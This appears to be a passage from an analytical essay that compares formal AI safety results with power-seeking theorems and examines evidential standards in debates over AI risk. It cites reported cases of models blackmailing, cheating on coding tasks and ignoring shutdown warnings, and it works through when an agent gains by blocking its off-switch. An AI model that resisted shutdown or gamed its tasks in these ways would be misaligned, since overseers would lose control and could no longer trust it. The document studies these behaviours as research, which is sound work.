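Thorstad is strict partly because he is criticizing a strong claim, that a wide range of agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. This is much stronger than the claim that some agent would defer, so it needs more support whatever the consequences of a mistake.

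### Evidence that counts in only one direction

A sharper dispute concerns the behavior of current models. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book cites incidents such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks as support for the theory that AI systems have "alien drives". But Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behavior weak evidence against that theory, because developers trained the models until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning could explain away anyone's good behavior. In their example, a coworker who brings in cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence that explanation is implausible.

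Counting bad behavior but not good behavior as evidence can be consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listed incidents would have a probability of 0.9 if the theory were true and 0.6 if it were false, while friendliness in everyday use would be equally likely either way. The incidents then multiply the odds of the theory by 1.5, and the friendliness leaves them unchanged. But anyone who counts the incidents as evidence for the theory must also count a failure to find them as evidence against it. If researchers had looked for such incidents and found none, the odds would have fallen to a quarter of what they were (0.1 divided by 0.4).

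People on AI safety forums sometimes complain that those who predict a danger get credit when it appears in a toy experiment but lose none when it disappears in a more realistic one. This complaint has a fair point, since judging predictions this way would be inconsistent. For example, anyone who became more worried when models ignored a shutdown warning to solve more math problems should have become less worried when clearer instructions made several of them comply. But the complaint is about how people credit predictions, and it does not show that any particular prediction is wrong.

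A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues complains, conversely, that when researchers demonstrate a dangerous behavior, people dismiss the setting as a toy, even though the aim was only to show that the behavior is plausible. This complaint is also fair, because a toy demonstration is an existence proof. Safe behavior in toy settings should then count as an existence proof too, as with the gridworld agents that learned to be neutral about when they shut down.

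Barnett and colleagues are not entirely even-handed either. They describe the alarming incidents as rare and humanlike, but take the growing obedience of models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that developers can make AI safer through trial and correction. Both kinds of evidence come from systems too weak to take over the world. If one kind is informative about stronger systems, the other may be too. Their best defense is that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power, giving developers time to notice and correct problems, but that would also be a reason to take early failures seriously.

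Thorstad has a similar lapse. Thorstad warns against drawing strong inferences from a single study when discussing the experiment with the math problems, which covered thirteen models. Yet the other paper illustrates the good judgment of language models with a short conversation with GPT-4o, and invites readers to try a second question on their preferred model. Thorstad does cite other research there, and doubting a general claim takes less evidence than establishing one. But the claim that language models are much less prone to exploit badly specified goals is also general, so the difference in treatment is hard to justify.

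Wording can also hide an uneven standard. *The Veto Variable* describes power-seeking as "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible. One could write the same sentence about deference, which researchers have proved for agents unsure of human wishes and measured in small trained models. Either sentence would mislead a reader who forgot how narrow the settings are. To prevent this, the paper lists the settings and limits its claim to them.

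### Five questions for five theorems

A fairer comparison asks the same questions of every result. The table covers three safety results and two failure results.

| Result | What agent is assumed? | What is the quantifier? | Which hard ingredient is taken as given? | Does it survive small errors? | Is there a known route by training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch theorem | One that maximizes a human's utility but is unsure what it is | Every such agent, if the human is rational | An agent with this goal and accurate beliefs | Sometimes, but a confident agent tolerates very little human error | Partial: models can estimate preferences with uncertainty, but giving an agent this goal is an open problem |
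| Utility indifference | One that maximizes a utility function with a compensating term | Every agent with that function | A correct shutdown routine and exact compensation | Only if interfering with the button is costly | Yes, for some simple learning algorithms |
| Quantilizer bound | One that samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution | Every quantilizer and every nonnegative cost | A base distribution with very rare disasters | Yes for errors in the proxy; errors in the base distribution can grow by a factor of 1/q | Approximations only |
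| 2021 power-seeking theorem | One that follows an optimal policy | Most rearrangements of any reward function | For predictions, a link between this count and the goals training produces | Yes, if the errors do not strongly favor shutdown | None to optimal policies in complicated environments |
| Training-compatible goals theorem | One that optimizes a goal that fits its training | At least n/(n + 1) of the rearranged goals | A random draw from the compatible goals | Yes, if the draw is nearly random | Partial: agents do learn unintended compatible goals, but nobody has shown that the draw is random |

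All five results assume an idealized agent. Four assume an agent that maximizes some quantity exactly, and the fifth assumes a quantilizer that ranks and samples actions exactly. If someone rejects the off-switch theorem because trained systems do not maximize expected utility, they therefore have a similar reason to doubt both failure theorems.

The quantifiers are harder to compare. Each safety result covers every agent of a certain design, so a developer who could build one would get the proven behavior. The failure results count possible goals, which is not how developers choose them. As a result, the hard ingredients differ too. Engineers might supply the one missing from a safety result through further work, such as building a better base distribution. The one missing from a failure result is a fact about what training produces, which researchers can only try to establish.

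Small errors affect the two groups differently. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that the value of shutting down can be slightly off if manipulation requires the agent to give up a lot of value, but must be more exact when it requires less. The agent that expects 10 from running and 2 from shutting down faces a 50% chance that someone presses its button. If it must give up 1 to block the button, the compensation of 8 can be up to 2 too low before blocking leaves it better off. If it must give up only 0.01, the compensation can be at most 0.02 too low.

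The failure theorems are more tolerant of small errors because they describe only a tendency. In the warehouse example, shutdown was best in two of the six ways to assign the rewards. If training made each of those two assignments 10% more likely than each of the others, the chance of shutdown would rise only from 33% to 35%. To reach 99%, training would have to make each of them about 200 times as likely as each of the others. For the training-compatible goals theorem, if exactly 10% of the goals favor shutdown, training would have to make each of those goals almost 900 times as likely as each of the rest to reach 99%. But developers are trying to produce such a large bias, so the theorems' tolerance of small errors is not evidence that developers will fail.

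A weaker safety claim can also allow more bad behavior. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it first resists or improperly influences the decision to shut it down. Eventual shutdown is easier to guarantee than obedience to every command, but it wouldn't be very reassuring if the agent could do serious harm before then.

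None of the five has a complete route from training to the idealized agent. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and the same is true of optimal policies in complicated environments. A prediction that a power-seeking agent will emerge needs evidence that training leads to one, even though nobody needs instructions for building it. Utility indifference has the most concrete route, since *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits the technique with interruptible versions of popular learning algorithms. Krakovna and Kramár can point to the unintended goal in CoinRun, but they leave the question of how realistic the random draw is to future work.

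The table supports a limited form of parity. Both groups of results rely on idealized agents, and neither fully shows how training would produce them, but the quality of their assumptions varies as much within each group as between them. Among the safety results, the quantilizer bound holds however wrong the proxy is, while exact indifference requires near-perfect compensation when the button is easy to block. Among the failure results, the 2021 theorem does not cover which goals training selects, while the later one assumes a random draw that fits current language models poorly. Accepting or rejecting either group as a whole would ignore these differences.
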